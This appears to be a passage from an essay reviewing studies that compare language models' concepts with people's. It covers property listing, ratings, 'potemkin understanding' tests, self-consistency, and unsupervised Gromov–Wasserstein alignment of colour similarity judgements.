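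The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an average correlation of about 0.37, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5.4 and 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.6. Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that two separate panels of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer internal states and emotions. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

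In a second experiment, the models had to give five clues, without using synonyms, that would let a partner guess a word. The categories were also different, covering what kind of thing the word names, its parts and qualities, the situations it belongs to, and thoughts and feelings. For 236 abstract words, the best correlation was 0.33 according to the main text and 0.36 according to the appendix, compared with 0.91 for two panels of people.

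They then had the models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion, morality and time, by scoring their agreement with statements like "I relate this word with human emotion" from 1 to 7. The best model now reached 0.76, and larger models generally did better.

| Task | Best model | Best correlation | GPT-5.4 | Two panels of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of 293 abstract nouns | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
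| Clues for 236 abstract words | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.33 or 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Clues for 119 concrete words | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.92 or 0.97 |
| Ratings of 751 nouns | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.89 or 0.78 |

The two figures in some cells come from different parts of the paper. For the ratings, the gap between people and the best model has almost closed if two panels of people agree at 0.78, but not if they agree at 0.89.

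In free listing, the models did better on concrete words than on abstract ones, but their best correlation for concrete words was only 0.53, far below the figure for people. It is therefore doubtful that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, which is what Chlapanis and colleagues conclude.

### One person and a panel

A correlation of 0.37 looks dismal beside 0.97, but the second number compares the average of one group of people with the average of another. Averaging removes much of the variation between individuals, so two panels agree far more closely than two people do. A formula that Chlapanis and colleagues used for their estimates, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, shows by how much. If two individuals correlate at *r*<sub>1</sub>, two panels of *N* people each should correlate at

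*r*<sub>*N*</sub> = *N* × *r*<sub>1</sub>/(1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*<sub>1</sub>).

The clue experiment had about 30 people per word. If two individuals correlated at only 0.25, the formula would give 7.5/8.25, or 0.91, the correlation between two panels. On the same assumptions, one person would correlate with a panel at √(0.25 × 0.91), or about 0.48. The best models' 0.33 or 0.36 is below that, but the gap is much smaller than the gap from 0.91. Each model's results were averaged over ten runs, which removes some random variation, and the gap would be larger if each person's results were averaged in the same way.

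The rating task gives the opposite result. About 24 people rated each word, and the same calculation puts a single person's correlation with the panel between 0.3 and 0.5. The best model's correlation is 0.76, so it predicts the average rating better than a typical person would. Predicting the average isn't quite the same as rating words as a person does, because a model might do it by learning what people say on average, and no individual has the average person's concept.

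These calculations assume that people vary at random around one common pattern. If Marti and colleagues are right that people have several distinct versions of a concept, a panel's average may match none of those versions, and a model could match one group of people well but the average poorly.

Sorting properties into categories creates another problem. When "sun" is given as a property of "sympathy", it could easily be classed as something people see instead of a verbal association. In the 2018 study, two human coders agreed about 77% of the time. The language model that sorted the new properties agreed with an expert about 67% of the time. Chlapanis and colleagues checked the results for three models by hand-sorting their properties, and the correlations barely changed. But the original study's coders didn't do this sorting. If the new coders drew the line between sensory properties and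 associations differently, all 21 models would look less like people than they are, and more like each other. This probably doesn't account for the whole gap, but it would be safer to have the same coders sort people's and models' answers without knowing which were which.

### Why ratings and lists can disagree

Londoners know that the Underground gets hot in summer and would say so if asked. But if asked for four words about it, many would mention trains, tunnels or crowds instead. A rating shows whether a person can judge a feature when someone points it out, while a list shows which features come to mind first. A person can therefore match others on ratings but not on lists.

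Chlapanis and colleagues similarly conclude that models can recover the dimensions people use if a question names those dimensions, but don't use them in a human way when generating words freely. They also report related features inside two small models. They attribute the models' reliance on verbal associations to training on text prediction, and doubt that larger models or better text would remove it.

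Part of the difference could also arise because developers train chatbots to give clear and useful explanations. A chatbot that responds to "justice" with "fairness, law, equality, rights" is giving a sensible, dictionary-like answer, whereas a person might think of a courtroom or of being angry at a teacher. Comparing each chatbot with the same model before its conversational training would help to show how much of the difference comes from that training.

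Having a concept may still depend partly on which features come to mind first. If a system connects "grief" with tears or loss only when asked about them, the concept plays a different role in its thinking than in a person's, even if the system answers every direct question correctly. How much this matters depends on how much of a concept's role must match for two concepts to be the same. The lists will matter less to a theorist who counts only the inferences a thinker can draw than to one who also counts those she usually draws.

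People's answers to different tasks also tend to fit together. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, a 2023 paper by Siddharth Suresh and colleagues, found this for tools, reptiles and amphibians, but did not find it in language models. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a conceptual core that stays much the same across tasks, while a model's word meanings depend on the surrounding text (quoted in *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories*). If they are right, a different result from each task would be evidence that a model lacks a human-like concept, even if each result were fairly close to people's. The experiment tested only models from 2023 or earlier. It also covered only concrete things, so it leaves open whether people's ideas of "justice" are equally stable.

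The 2026 ratings also cover the senses, which Xu and colleagues had tested in older models. On the sensory dimensions, Claude Opus 4.6 correlated with people at 0.87 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.88. On the single dimension about movement, they reached only 0.39 and 0.12, so the weakness on movement persists in much newer models. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, reached 0.69 on movement, higher than any of the larger models. It would be surprising for a small text-trained model to have knowledge of movement that the others lack, so the others may instead have interpreted the statement about movement differently from people.

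### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

When a teacher asks a student what a haiku is and hears "a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables", she usually concludes from that one answer that the student knows. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this inference is reasonable for people and why it may not work for machines.

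People misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A student might think, for instance, that the middle line has eight syllables. He would then define haikus incorrectly, write them with the same error and reject correct ones. Because his mistakes are consistent with each other, one good question is likely to expose them.

Mancoridis and colleagues put this in mathematical terms. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that gives 1 to every valid definition or example and 0 to every invalid one, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that, for every interpretation *f* that a human might have,

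if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who answers all the keystone questions in *S* correctly has understood the concept. This inference applies only to human interpretations of the concept. If a machine can have interpretations that no person would have, it may answer every question in *S* correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

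Kripke's "quus" likewise agrees with addition on every sum the woman has tried but differs on others. A teacher can ignore quus because children don't make that mistake, but she has much less reason to ignore such possibilities in a machine, which could make kinds of mistakes that no child makes.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether language models that can define a concept can also apply it. They used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples of the concept, write its own examples and edit others.

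The failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both writing and editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that guessing yes or no, which is wrong half the time, would score 1. The models were therefore wrong on about 28% of the classification questions. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then produced a poem whose lines did not rhyme as they should. When asked, it said that they did not rhyme.

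Reciting a definition may be too easy a test, so Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further questions.

The result is striking, but it needs a comparison with people. Many people can define a prime number and still call 91 prime. Some of the tasks were also hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. One asked for a 3 × 3 table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes in which no player can do better without another doing worse. An economist who understood the idea could still make a mistake if she had to answer quickly. Similarly, a model that reads text as tokens may have trouble counting syllables even if it has no false belief about haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues defend their tasks with examples of mistakes that people who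 understood the concepts would not make. The examples are convincing for the rhymes, but testing people on the same tasks would have supported the overall rates better.

The labels in psychology are also less certain than those in game theory. For the classification task, three experts judged whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the majority view became the label. A model that disagreed with the label might have misapplied the concept or might have read the post differently.

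### Agreeing with oneself

A model could fail the potemkin test because it has a stable but unusual concept, or because it has no stable concept at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether what they had produced was an example. Random answers, which would be contradictory half the time, score 1 on the study's scale. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so both contradicted themselves about 30% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. Both were trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, which may have helped.

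In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. Since they might approve everything they wrote, they also had to produce slightly wrong answers for grading. A wrong grade means that the model made a mistake in either answering or grading, so Mancoridis and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on misunderstanding. They report an average of 0.62, which is again double the actual error rate, so about 31% of the grades were wrong. o3-mini scored 0.66, despite its consistency on the first test.

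All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may well make fewer such mistakes. But the argument about keystones applies to any machine whose possible misunderstandings differ from ours, however often it makes these mistakes.

Consistency is also a limited defence, because DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself about its own examples but still failed at editing about half the time. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) examines this limit with a guessing game. One player knows a secret pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, and can send the other player only one of six descriptions of size. The other player sees two lists of ten objects and must work out which of the 100 possible pairs is the secret one.

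"About the size of a football" describes the grapefruit and the faucet best, but it fits 468 of the game's 1,118 objects, so it does little to narrow the choice. "About the size of a chicken egg" describes them less well but fits only 231 objects. A player could sensibly send either the best description or the one most likely to lead to a correct guess, and Huynh calculated both for each round.

Huynh tested seven small models and showed them each round twice, with the options in a different order. A model can repeat a choice without responding to the objects. If it picks "football" 93% of the time whatever the objects are, it will repeat itself about 87% of the time. Huynh therefore subtracted the repetition that a model's general preferences would produce. He scored each model's choices in three ways, and in all 21 combinations of model and scoring rule, the choices depended on the objects.

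In eight of the 21, however, the choices were not detectably closer to the most informative option than random choices would be. In five, they described the objects worse than random choices would. Huynh could not identify what about the objects the models were responding to. The models' responses were consistent, but those of the classifier that labelled snowy backgrounds "wolf" may have been just as consistent.

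Huynh's result does not show that the models differ from people, because no people have played the game for the study yet. The word "alignment" in the study's title means closeness to the two calculated strategies. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion adjustable numbers, and the result appeared for only one of the four kinds of description Huynh tried, which was size. Huynh is still right that a consistent pattern of answers shows that something in the machine is stable, but not that it is the concept the researcher had in mind.

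### Interpreting mismatches and matches

Huynh also had the models answer with a letter instead of repeating the description. Their choices then no longer depended on the objects, and in 11 of 32 conditions a model chose the same letter every time. Anyone who had used only this format would have concluded that the models could not connect objects with sizes. A mismatch with people is therefore good evidence of a different concept only if it persists when the wording and format change in ways that would not affect a person's answers.

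The goal of training also matters. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the exact next word, even when another word would mean the same thing. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) changed this for nine small models by adding up the probabilities of the next word and its synonyms. For example, if a sentence says that a sticker can be "placed" somewhere, and the model gives "placed" a probability of 20%, "put" 10% and "attached" 10%, ordinary training uses only the 20%, while the new training uses the total of 40%.

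After this training, which used only about two million tokens of text, the similarities between the models' sentence vectors matched human similarity judgements more closely. Training with random sets of words in place of the synonyms did not help as much, so the meanings of the words must have contributed. This comparison with people used the models' vectors instead of their answers, and all nine models were small. Still, the result is a reason not to treat one model's mismatch as a limit on what any text-trained model could learn.

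A mismatch is most informative when it appears in several tasks and other explanations seem weak. Among the ratings, the models' difficulty with movement comes closest to meeting this standard, since two studies found it using different words and models. The shortage of emotions in free lists also has some support, because it appears in models from several companies. In both cases, strict sameness looks doubtful if ratings of movement or thoughts of emotion are part of a concept's content. Correspondence is much easier to defend, because a model's concept of grief may be associated with fewer feelings than a person's and still match it better than any of the model's other concepts do.

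Matches between human and model behaviour need to be interpreted just as carefully. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if researchers can find no measurable difference between grounded and ungrounded systems, they have little reason to say that grounding matters for the question they are studying. This is a fair argument about how well a system predicts human behaviour, but it is less convincing about whether two concepts are the same, since a blind and a sighted person could give the same ratings of colour words and still differ in what they have experienced.

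In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) raise the possibility that language already contains a great deal of sensory information. If so, a text-only model may match people on smell because it learned from text written by people who can smell, and the match would not show that smelling is unimportant for the concept of a rose.

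People and models can also give matching answers through quite different processes. The ratings that Xu and colleagues used had been public since 2019 and 2020, so a model may have seen some of them in training. A model could also infer a rating from what people usually write, or from something like a person's understanding. At the extreme, Block's lookup table would match a person's answers just by retrieving stored ones. Asking about new words makes it less likely that a model remembers the answers, but it doesn't show how the model produced them.

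Mistakes can sometimes be better evidence of a model's concepts than correct answers. Suppose a model writes haikus with eight syllables in the middle line instead of seven, rejects correct haikus, and defines a haiku by the same mistaken rule. Its concept of a haiku would be different from ours, but coherent. If the model instead gives the right definition but makes mistakes that follow no discernible rule, it is much less clear that a single concept lies behind its answers.

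## Matching concepts by their relations alone

Researchers who compare people's ratings and free lists with a model's use words to match them, comparing the model's answers about "grief" with people's answers about "grief". A harder test would hide the words. An observer would know only how similar a person's concepts are to one another, and how similar a model's are to one another, and would have to work out which of the person's concepts corresponds to which of the model's. Some philosophers have argued that relations among concepts could never show that two thinkers share a concept.

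### Fodor and Lepore's objection

Many defenders of conceptual role say that a concept's content depends on the whole web of concepts around it, a view called holism. In *Holism* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that this view has an absurd consequence. Since no two people have the same web, no two people would have any concept with the same content. In a passage that Goldstone and Rogosky quote, Fodor and Lepore conclude that if two people's webs differ, at most one of them ever has thoughts about red.

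A holist could answer that only some connections matter. The concept of red might include the fact that red is a colour, but not the fact that the neighbour's door is red. She would then have to say which connections matter and why, and philosophers have never agreed on that.

The more popular answer is that two webs need only be similar. Fodor's objection that similarity presupposes sameness applies here. In 1998 he stated it as a dilemma about two people who share most of their beliefs about George Washington. If the shared beliefs are strictly the same, then some contents are identical in different webs. If they are only similar, the explanation is circular, because similarity of content is what it was supposed to explain. Fodor thought the same problem arose for theories that count shared features or measure distances in a mental space.

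### Looking for the best match

Goldstone and Rogosky agree with Fodor that people must be able to share concepts, but they think it is enough for two people's concepts to correspond, meaning that each is the other's best match.

Their program, ABSURDIST, looks for such matches using two tables. Each table lists how dissimilar every concept in one system is to every other concept in the same system. For example, someone who speaks English and German could rate the similarities among "cat", "dog", "lion", "shark" and "tortoise", and separately those among "Katze", "Hund", "Löwe", "Hai" and "Schildkröte". The program would then have to pair "cat" with "Katze" without any information that connects the two lists. It works as follows:

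1. It creates a unit for every possible pairing of a concept *q* from one table with a concept *x* from the other. Each unit has an activation *C* between 0 and 1, which starts near 0.5.
2. It calculates the support *R* that each pairing gets from the others: *R*(*q*, *x*) = Σ *e*<sup>−|*D*(*q*, *r*) − *D*(*x*, *y*)|</sup> × *C*(*r*, *y*)/(min(*m*, *n*) − 1). Here *D* is the distance between two concepts in one table, *m* and *n* are the numbers of concepts in the tables, and the sum covers every other concept *r* in the first table and *y* in the second.
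3. It calculates the inhibition *I*, which is the average activation of the rival pairings that use *q* or *x*.
4. It combines these into *N* = α*E* + β*R* − χ*I*, where *E* is any outside evidence for the pairing, such as a shared label, and the three weights add up to 1.
5. If *N* is positive, the new activation is *C* + *N*(1 − *C*). If *N* is negative, it is *C* + *N* × *C*.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, usually 4,000 times, and accepts the pairings that end with an activation above 0.55.

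The second step contributes most to finding the matches. It strongly supports pairing *q* with *x* if *q* is as far from *r* as *x* is from *y* and if *r* and *y* already look like a match.

Suppose two people both put red and orange at a distance of 1, orange and blue at 2, and red and blue at 3. Goldstone and Rogosky mostly used weights of 0 for outside evidence, 0.4 for support and 0.6 for inhibition. If the unit for every pairing starts at exactly 0.5, red with red has a support of 0.57, while red with orange and red with blue have 0.47 each. After one round, red with red has fallen to 0.46 and the two wrong pairings to 0.44. The wrong pairings keep falling faster, so they inhibit the correct ones less each round, and after a few rounds the correct ones begin to rise.

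### Noise, missing concepts and a little outside help

To test the program, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random on a flat surface, copied them, and moved each copy slightly. The program then had to pair every point with its copy. When the random shifts were about 0.3% of the width of the surface, it paired every point correctly less than half the time with three points, 74% of the time with five and 92% with 15. Adding points creates more possible wrong pairings, but it also gives each point a more distinctive set of distances to the others. With shifts of 0.6%, the program found all 15 pairs in 17% of runs, whereas random guessing would find them about once in 1.3 trillion attempts.

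The program could also handle concepts that only one person has. Suppose Joan knows about truffles but not morels, John knows about morels but not truffles, and the two of them share the concepts of mushroom, fungus and spores. The program can pair the three shared concepts and leave truffle and morel unmatched. In another test, two points had identical sets of distances to the other points, and the program still told them apart by using the distances among those other points.

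A little outside information greatly improved the matching. With 15 points and 0.6% noise, the program found 31% of the correct pairs by relations alone. Goldstone and Rogosky then gave one correct pair a high starting activation. The average rose far above 35.6%, the most it could have reached if only that pair had benefited, because each correct pair supports others. The program also did best when the outside evidence *E* and the support *R* had equal weight. External grounding and conceptual role each made the other more useful here, although they are often presented as competing theories of meaning.

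These results weaken Fodor's objection, but they come from very favourable conditions. The second system was a copy of the first with tiny errors, whereas Marti and colleagues found large differences between people even about finches and whales. The program also requires both tables to record the same relation on the same scale, since otherwise it couldn't compare a distance of 7 in Joan's table with a distance of 7 in John's. This is much less than Fodor thought necessary, because Joan and John need not share a single belief about mushrooms, but something other than the pattern of numbers must still determine that both tables record dissimilarity.

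### Phlogiston and oxygen

Scientific revolutions are a harder test, because the two systems of concepts differ by more than small errors. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists with fundamentally different views of what exists cannot translate each other's concepts one at a time. A modern chemist who wants to understand phlogiston has to learn the old theory as a whole, because hers has no equivalent concept.

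Some of the old vocabulary is easier to translate. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned brightly. He called it dephlogisticated air, and Lavoisier called it oxygen. The two men had different theories of the gas, but their concepts of it correspond well. Priestley's concept of phlogiston would then be like John's concept of the morel, with no counterpart in the other system. So Kuhn may be right about phlogiston even if chemists can translate many related concepts.

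A program that used only similarity could wrongly pair phlogiston with oxygen, because both concepts are closely connected with burning, rusting and breathing. But phlogiston was supposed to leave a burning metal, while oxygen joins it. ABSURDIST's tables record only how similar two concepts are. Goldstone and Rogosky left out relations such as "causes" and "is part of" to see how much could be done without them.

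### Six ways to pair three colours

More recent studies use a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. It also starts from two tables of distances, *D* and *D*′, but instead of letting pairings compete, it looks for the set of pairings with the smallest total mismatch:

GWD = min<sub>Γ</sub> Σ<sub>*i*,*j*,*k*,*l*</sub> (*D*<sub>*ij*</sub> − *D*′<sub>*kl*</sub>)² Γ<sub>*ik*</sub> Γ<sub>*jl*</sub>.

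Γ is a table of matches, and Γ<sub>*ik*</sub> is the amount of item *i* in the first system that goes to item *k* in the second. If *i* goes to *k* and *j* goes to *l*, the distance between *i* and *j* should equal the distance between *k* and *l*. The formula squares any difference and adds up the results.

Three colours can be paired with three colours in only six ways, so we can check them all. The first column of figures below uses the distances from the earlier example, with red–orange at 1, orange–blue at 2 and red–blue at 3. The second uses 2, 2 and 3. Each figure is the sum of the squared differences for the three pairs of colours.

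| Red, orange and blue go with | Mismatch for distances 1, 2, 3 | Mismatch for distances 2, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Red, orange, blue | 0 | 0 |
| Blue, orange, red | 2 | 0 |
| Orange, red, blue | 2 | 2 |
| Orange, blue, red | 6 | 2 |
| Blue, red, orange | 6 | 2 |
| Red, blue, orange | 8 | 2 |

Only the correct pairing fits perfectly when the distances between red, orange and blue are 1, 2 and 3. But if orange is equally far from red and blue, as with distances of 2, 2 and 3, swapping red and blue fits just as well.

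For 93 colours, the number of possible pairings has 145 digits, so no computer can check them all. The program starts from a random table of matches, improves it until small changes no longer help, and then starts again from another random table. After several hundred attempts, researchers keep the table with the smallest mismatch, though the program may have missed a better one. They look at the labels only after choosing the table, to calculate the matching rate, which is the share of colours whose strongest match is the same colour in the other system. Guessing would give a rate of about 1.1%.

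### The inverted spectrum without labels

Someone with inverted colour experience would be detectable with one of the two sets of distances but not the other. Suppose that ripe tomatoes look to Nora the way blueberries look to everyone else, and vice versa, while oranges look the same to her as to others. If other people's distances are 1, 2 and 3, Nora will say that an orange looks more like a blueberry than like a tomato. A program that ignores the labels will match her tomato with other people's blueberry, which exposes the inversion. If the distances are 2, 2 and 3, her table will be the same as everyone else's, so the inversion can't be detected from it.

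*Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) compared people's colour judgements without using labels, because pairing one person's red with another's from the outset would assume the answer. In the study, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of them probably with red-green deficiencies, rated how dissimilar the two colours in a pair looked. The experiment used 93 colours, which make 4,371 pairs if each colour is also paired with itself.

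Kawakita and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical vision and matched one group's table to the other's. On average, 51% of the colours were matched to the same colour in the other group. The right colour was among the three strongest matches 83% of the time and the five strongest 94% of the time, so most of the errors were probably between similar shades. Colour-blind groups matched each other slightly better, at 57%. But between a typical group and a colour-blind one, only 3.8% of the colours were matched correctly, which is not much better than guessing. Reds and greens are close together in the colour-blind groups' tables but far apart in the typical groups' tables.

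This is good evidence that typical colour space, as a group of people reports it, is uneven enough to identify most colours by their relations alone. It is weaker evidence about any particular person. The title's question is about two individuals, but the study compares only groups, and if one person in 100 were like Nora, her ratings would hardly change a group's average. Nobody rated more than 162 pairs, and Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals would take over 4,000 ratings from each.

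Researchers also disagree about what a successful match would show, even between individuals. Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as necessary for having the same experience, but not sufficient. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes a more ambitious approach that defines the experience of red by its relations to other experiences, such as being more like orange than like blue. If that is right, a perfect match would be sufficient. Bosten and Franklin have doubts about similarity ratings because the eye, the pathways from it and several areas of the brain all process colour, and differences at any of these stages could change how similar two colours seem.

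### GPT-4 and 93 colours

In an earlier study of language models, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used the same colours and the same people's ratings. They had GPT-3.5 and a 2023 version of GPT-4 rate every pair, and calculated two further tables from standard colour spaces. RGB describes a colour by the amounts of red, green and blue light a screen emits. Engineers designed LAB so that distances within it would roughly reflect how different colours look to people. The results for each, compared with people who have typical colour vision, were:

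| Compared with typical colour vision | Correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

LAB's correlation with human judgement is almost as high as GPT-4's and higher than GPT-3.5's. But matching colours by their relations alone correctly identifies 85 of the 93 colours for GPT-4 and four for LAB. A correlation can be high when only the broad pattern is right. If ten reds are all similar to each other and very different from ten blues, shuffling the reds among themselves will leave the correlation high. In simulations for their 2025 study, Kawakita and colleagues built pairs of tables that all correlated at about 0.7, and the matching rates ranged from near perfect to chance.

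The matching rate can also mislead. GPT-3.5's 11.8% understates how much of the human pattern it reproduced, because its wrong matches were mostly similar colours. LAB may also be at a disadvantage because of the response scale. People answered from 0 to 7, so they had to squeeze all the large differences in near the top. The models used the same scale, but the LAB formula has no such ceiling. The kind of correlation in the table compares only the order of the distances, so stretching doesn't affect it, but the alignment program compares the distances themselves. Kawakita and colleagues rescaled every table of distances to run from 0 to 1, which does not remove uneven stretching. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025), which applies the method to people's and models' emotional responses, first gives both tables the same spread of values. Doing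 this for the colours would show how much of LAB's failure is due to the scale.

GPT-4's 91.4% is also much higher than the 51% for two groups of people, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 matches people better than they match each other. The GPT-4 comparison used the average of all 426 people, which contains less random variation than the average of 128, and GPT-4 rated every pair of colours five times. The two studies also prepared the human tables differently. A fairer comparison would treat people and models in the same way.

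A matching rate measures how precisely one system's shades fit into another's arrangement, which is only part of having a concept and perhaps not the most important part. As the row for colour-blind people shows, they match typical perceivers far less well than GPT-4 does. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that GPT-4 has the ordinary concept of red and that a colour-blind man, who stops at red lights and accepts correction about the colour of his jacket, does not.

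### What the colour codes contribute

The people in the study saw coloured patches, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received six-character codes. The first two characters give the amount of red light, the next two green and the last two blue, each from 00 to FF (0 to 255). Pure red is FF0000, blue is 0000FF and a common orange is FFA500. A model could compare these codes as numbers without any information about how colours look. For example, the straight-line distance from red to orange is 165, and from red to blue about 361.

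We can check this with the RGB table, which contains exactly these distances. If GPT-4 had only been doing the arithmetic, its table would have matched people's as badly as the RGB table did. It must have used something else, probably including what people have written about colours. When Kawakita and colleagues gave the coloured patches themselves to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, the matching rate was only slightly lower.

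According to the preprint by Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), the prompt began by stating that people had described pairs of colours by their codes, so GPT-4 may have been predicting human answers, as with the ratings of how arousing people find a word. GPT-4 presumably learned mostly from English text, and the people in the study came from an English-speaking region, which could have made the match closer than it would be with speakers of other languages.

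The use of codes came from *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, in which Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues compared GPT models' similarity ratings with people's for six sets of sensory stimuli. The models' ratings reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral on which people place musical notes, with notes an octave apart close together. Marjieh and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on how much information about perception language contains, which is sensible because a model may miss information that is in the text. But their colour test used only 23 colours and calculated correlations with the colours already matched by label, so it could not show whether the relations alone would identify each colour.

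### Later studies

No direct repeat of the 93-colour experiment with newer models seems to have appeared, so the 91.4% figure depends on one study of a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. Related work supports the broad result more than the exact number. *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (2024) measured how different two colours are by comparing the words associated with them. The correlation between the models' differences and people's ranged from 0.32 for davinci-002, an older model, to 0.73 for a version of GPT-4. GPT-3.5 also reached about 0.7, so this measure does not show the large gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that unlabelled matching did. Schloss Lab's *New Publication* reports that GPT-4's ratings of how well 71 colours go with various concepts correlated strongly with people's across a range of prompts, which makes it less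 likely that GPT-4's success with colour depends on the wording of one prompt.

The method also works for things other than colours, though less well. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) matched people's similarity judgements about 1,854 objects with the internal representations of image networks. A version of CLIP, which learns from pictures with their captions, matched people on about 486 objects (26.2%), whereas guessing would match one. SimCLR, which learns from pictures without captions, produced no clear pattern of matches. This is plausibly because captions carry information about how people group objects that pictures alone don't make obvious, though the networks may differ in other ways too.

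### Seeing a material and describing it

The closest human parallel to matching a text-trained model with a sighted person is matching what one person sees with what the same person says. In *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024) showed 16 people 72 computer-generated images of soaps, rocks, squishy toys and blends of these. Each person arranged the images on a screen so that similar materials were close together, which gave one table of distances between the images. They also described each image's material, colour, texture and so on. Liao and colleagues used a language model to turn the descriptions into vectors, then calculated a second table of distances from those vectors.

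Averaged across people, the visual and verbal distances correlated at 0.74, almost as well as GPT-4's colour ratings correlated with people's. But the unlabelled alignment correctly matched only nine of the 72 images, or 12.5%. It usually matched soaps with soaps and rocks with rocks, but seldom picked the right image. The blends were harder still, perhaps because people had no settled name for something halfway between soap and rock. For individuals, the alignment correctly matched between one and five images, compared with an average of one by guessing.

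Liao and colleagues conclude that descriptions capture the broad categories but miss much of the visual detail. Part of the mismatch may come from the language model that converted the words into numbers, although a richer model improved the match only slightly. Much of the match depended on names, since the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the name of the material from the descriptions.

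The same people arranged the images and described them, so a low matching rate does not always mean that two thinkers have different concepts. It can also arise when one thinker's knowledge takes two forms, one more detailed than the other. For much the same reason, a text-only model that matched people's descriptions of soap perfectly could still fail to match their visual judgements.

The experiment also bears on whether Bender and Koller's imagined model could link its texts to its uncaptioned photographs by comparing their similarity structures. The two structures seem quite different. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports that the gap between vision models and text models is about three times the gap between two models of the same kind. Even CLIP, trained to match pictures with their captions, did only slightly better. Relations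 alone might let the imagined model tell the photographs of dogs from those of bridges, but probably not tell which dog is jumping.

### Ties, small sets and a single relation

When pairings fit equally well, as with the distances of 2, 2 and 3, alignment cannot show which is right. Real tables are rarely perfectly symmetrical, but they can be so close that noise determines whether the best fit is the right answer or a mirror image of it. A small change in the data could then reduce the matching rate from very high to almost nothing. Small sets are also unreliable because chance matches are common. With three items, one random guess in six gets everything right.

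Adding items helps with both problems, but even a table of 93 colours records only how similar the colours are to one another. It contains nothing about tomatoes, blood or stop lights, or about the rule that nothing can be red and green all over. Two systems could agree perfectly on the similarities and disagree about all of these. Such connections probably make up most of the content of concepts like "justice". The method also works even for concepts that don't refer to anything, so researchers could use it to compare people's and models' concepts of unicorns, griffins and dragons as easily as their concepts of horses.

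Tables of distances may also distort human similarity judgements. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that these judgements break the mathematical rules for distances. A distance is the same in both directions, but Tversky's participants tended to judge North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. A table with one number per pair cannot record this. The alignment formula would accept two numbers per pair, so researchers could keep the asymmetry by collecting ratings in both directions. The asymmetry might also help to break ties.

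### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for any theory that describes things by structure alone. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can learn from science what structure the physical world has, but not what has that structure. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about the world, because any collection with enough members has any structure we like.

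To prove this, suppose a relation *R* holds among the members of a set *A*, and let *B* be any other set of the same size. Pair each member *a* of *A* with a member *f*(*a*) of *B*, and define a new relation *R*′ that holds between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) exactly when *R* holds between *a* and *b*. *B* then has the same structure under *R*′ as *A* has under *R*. So if someone claims only that *some* relation gives the physical world a certain structure, the claim is true as long as the world contains enough things. Russell accepted the point in a letter to Newman.

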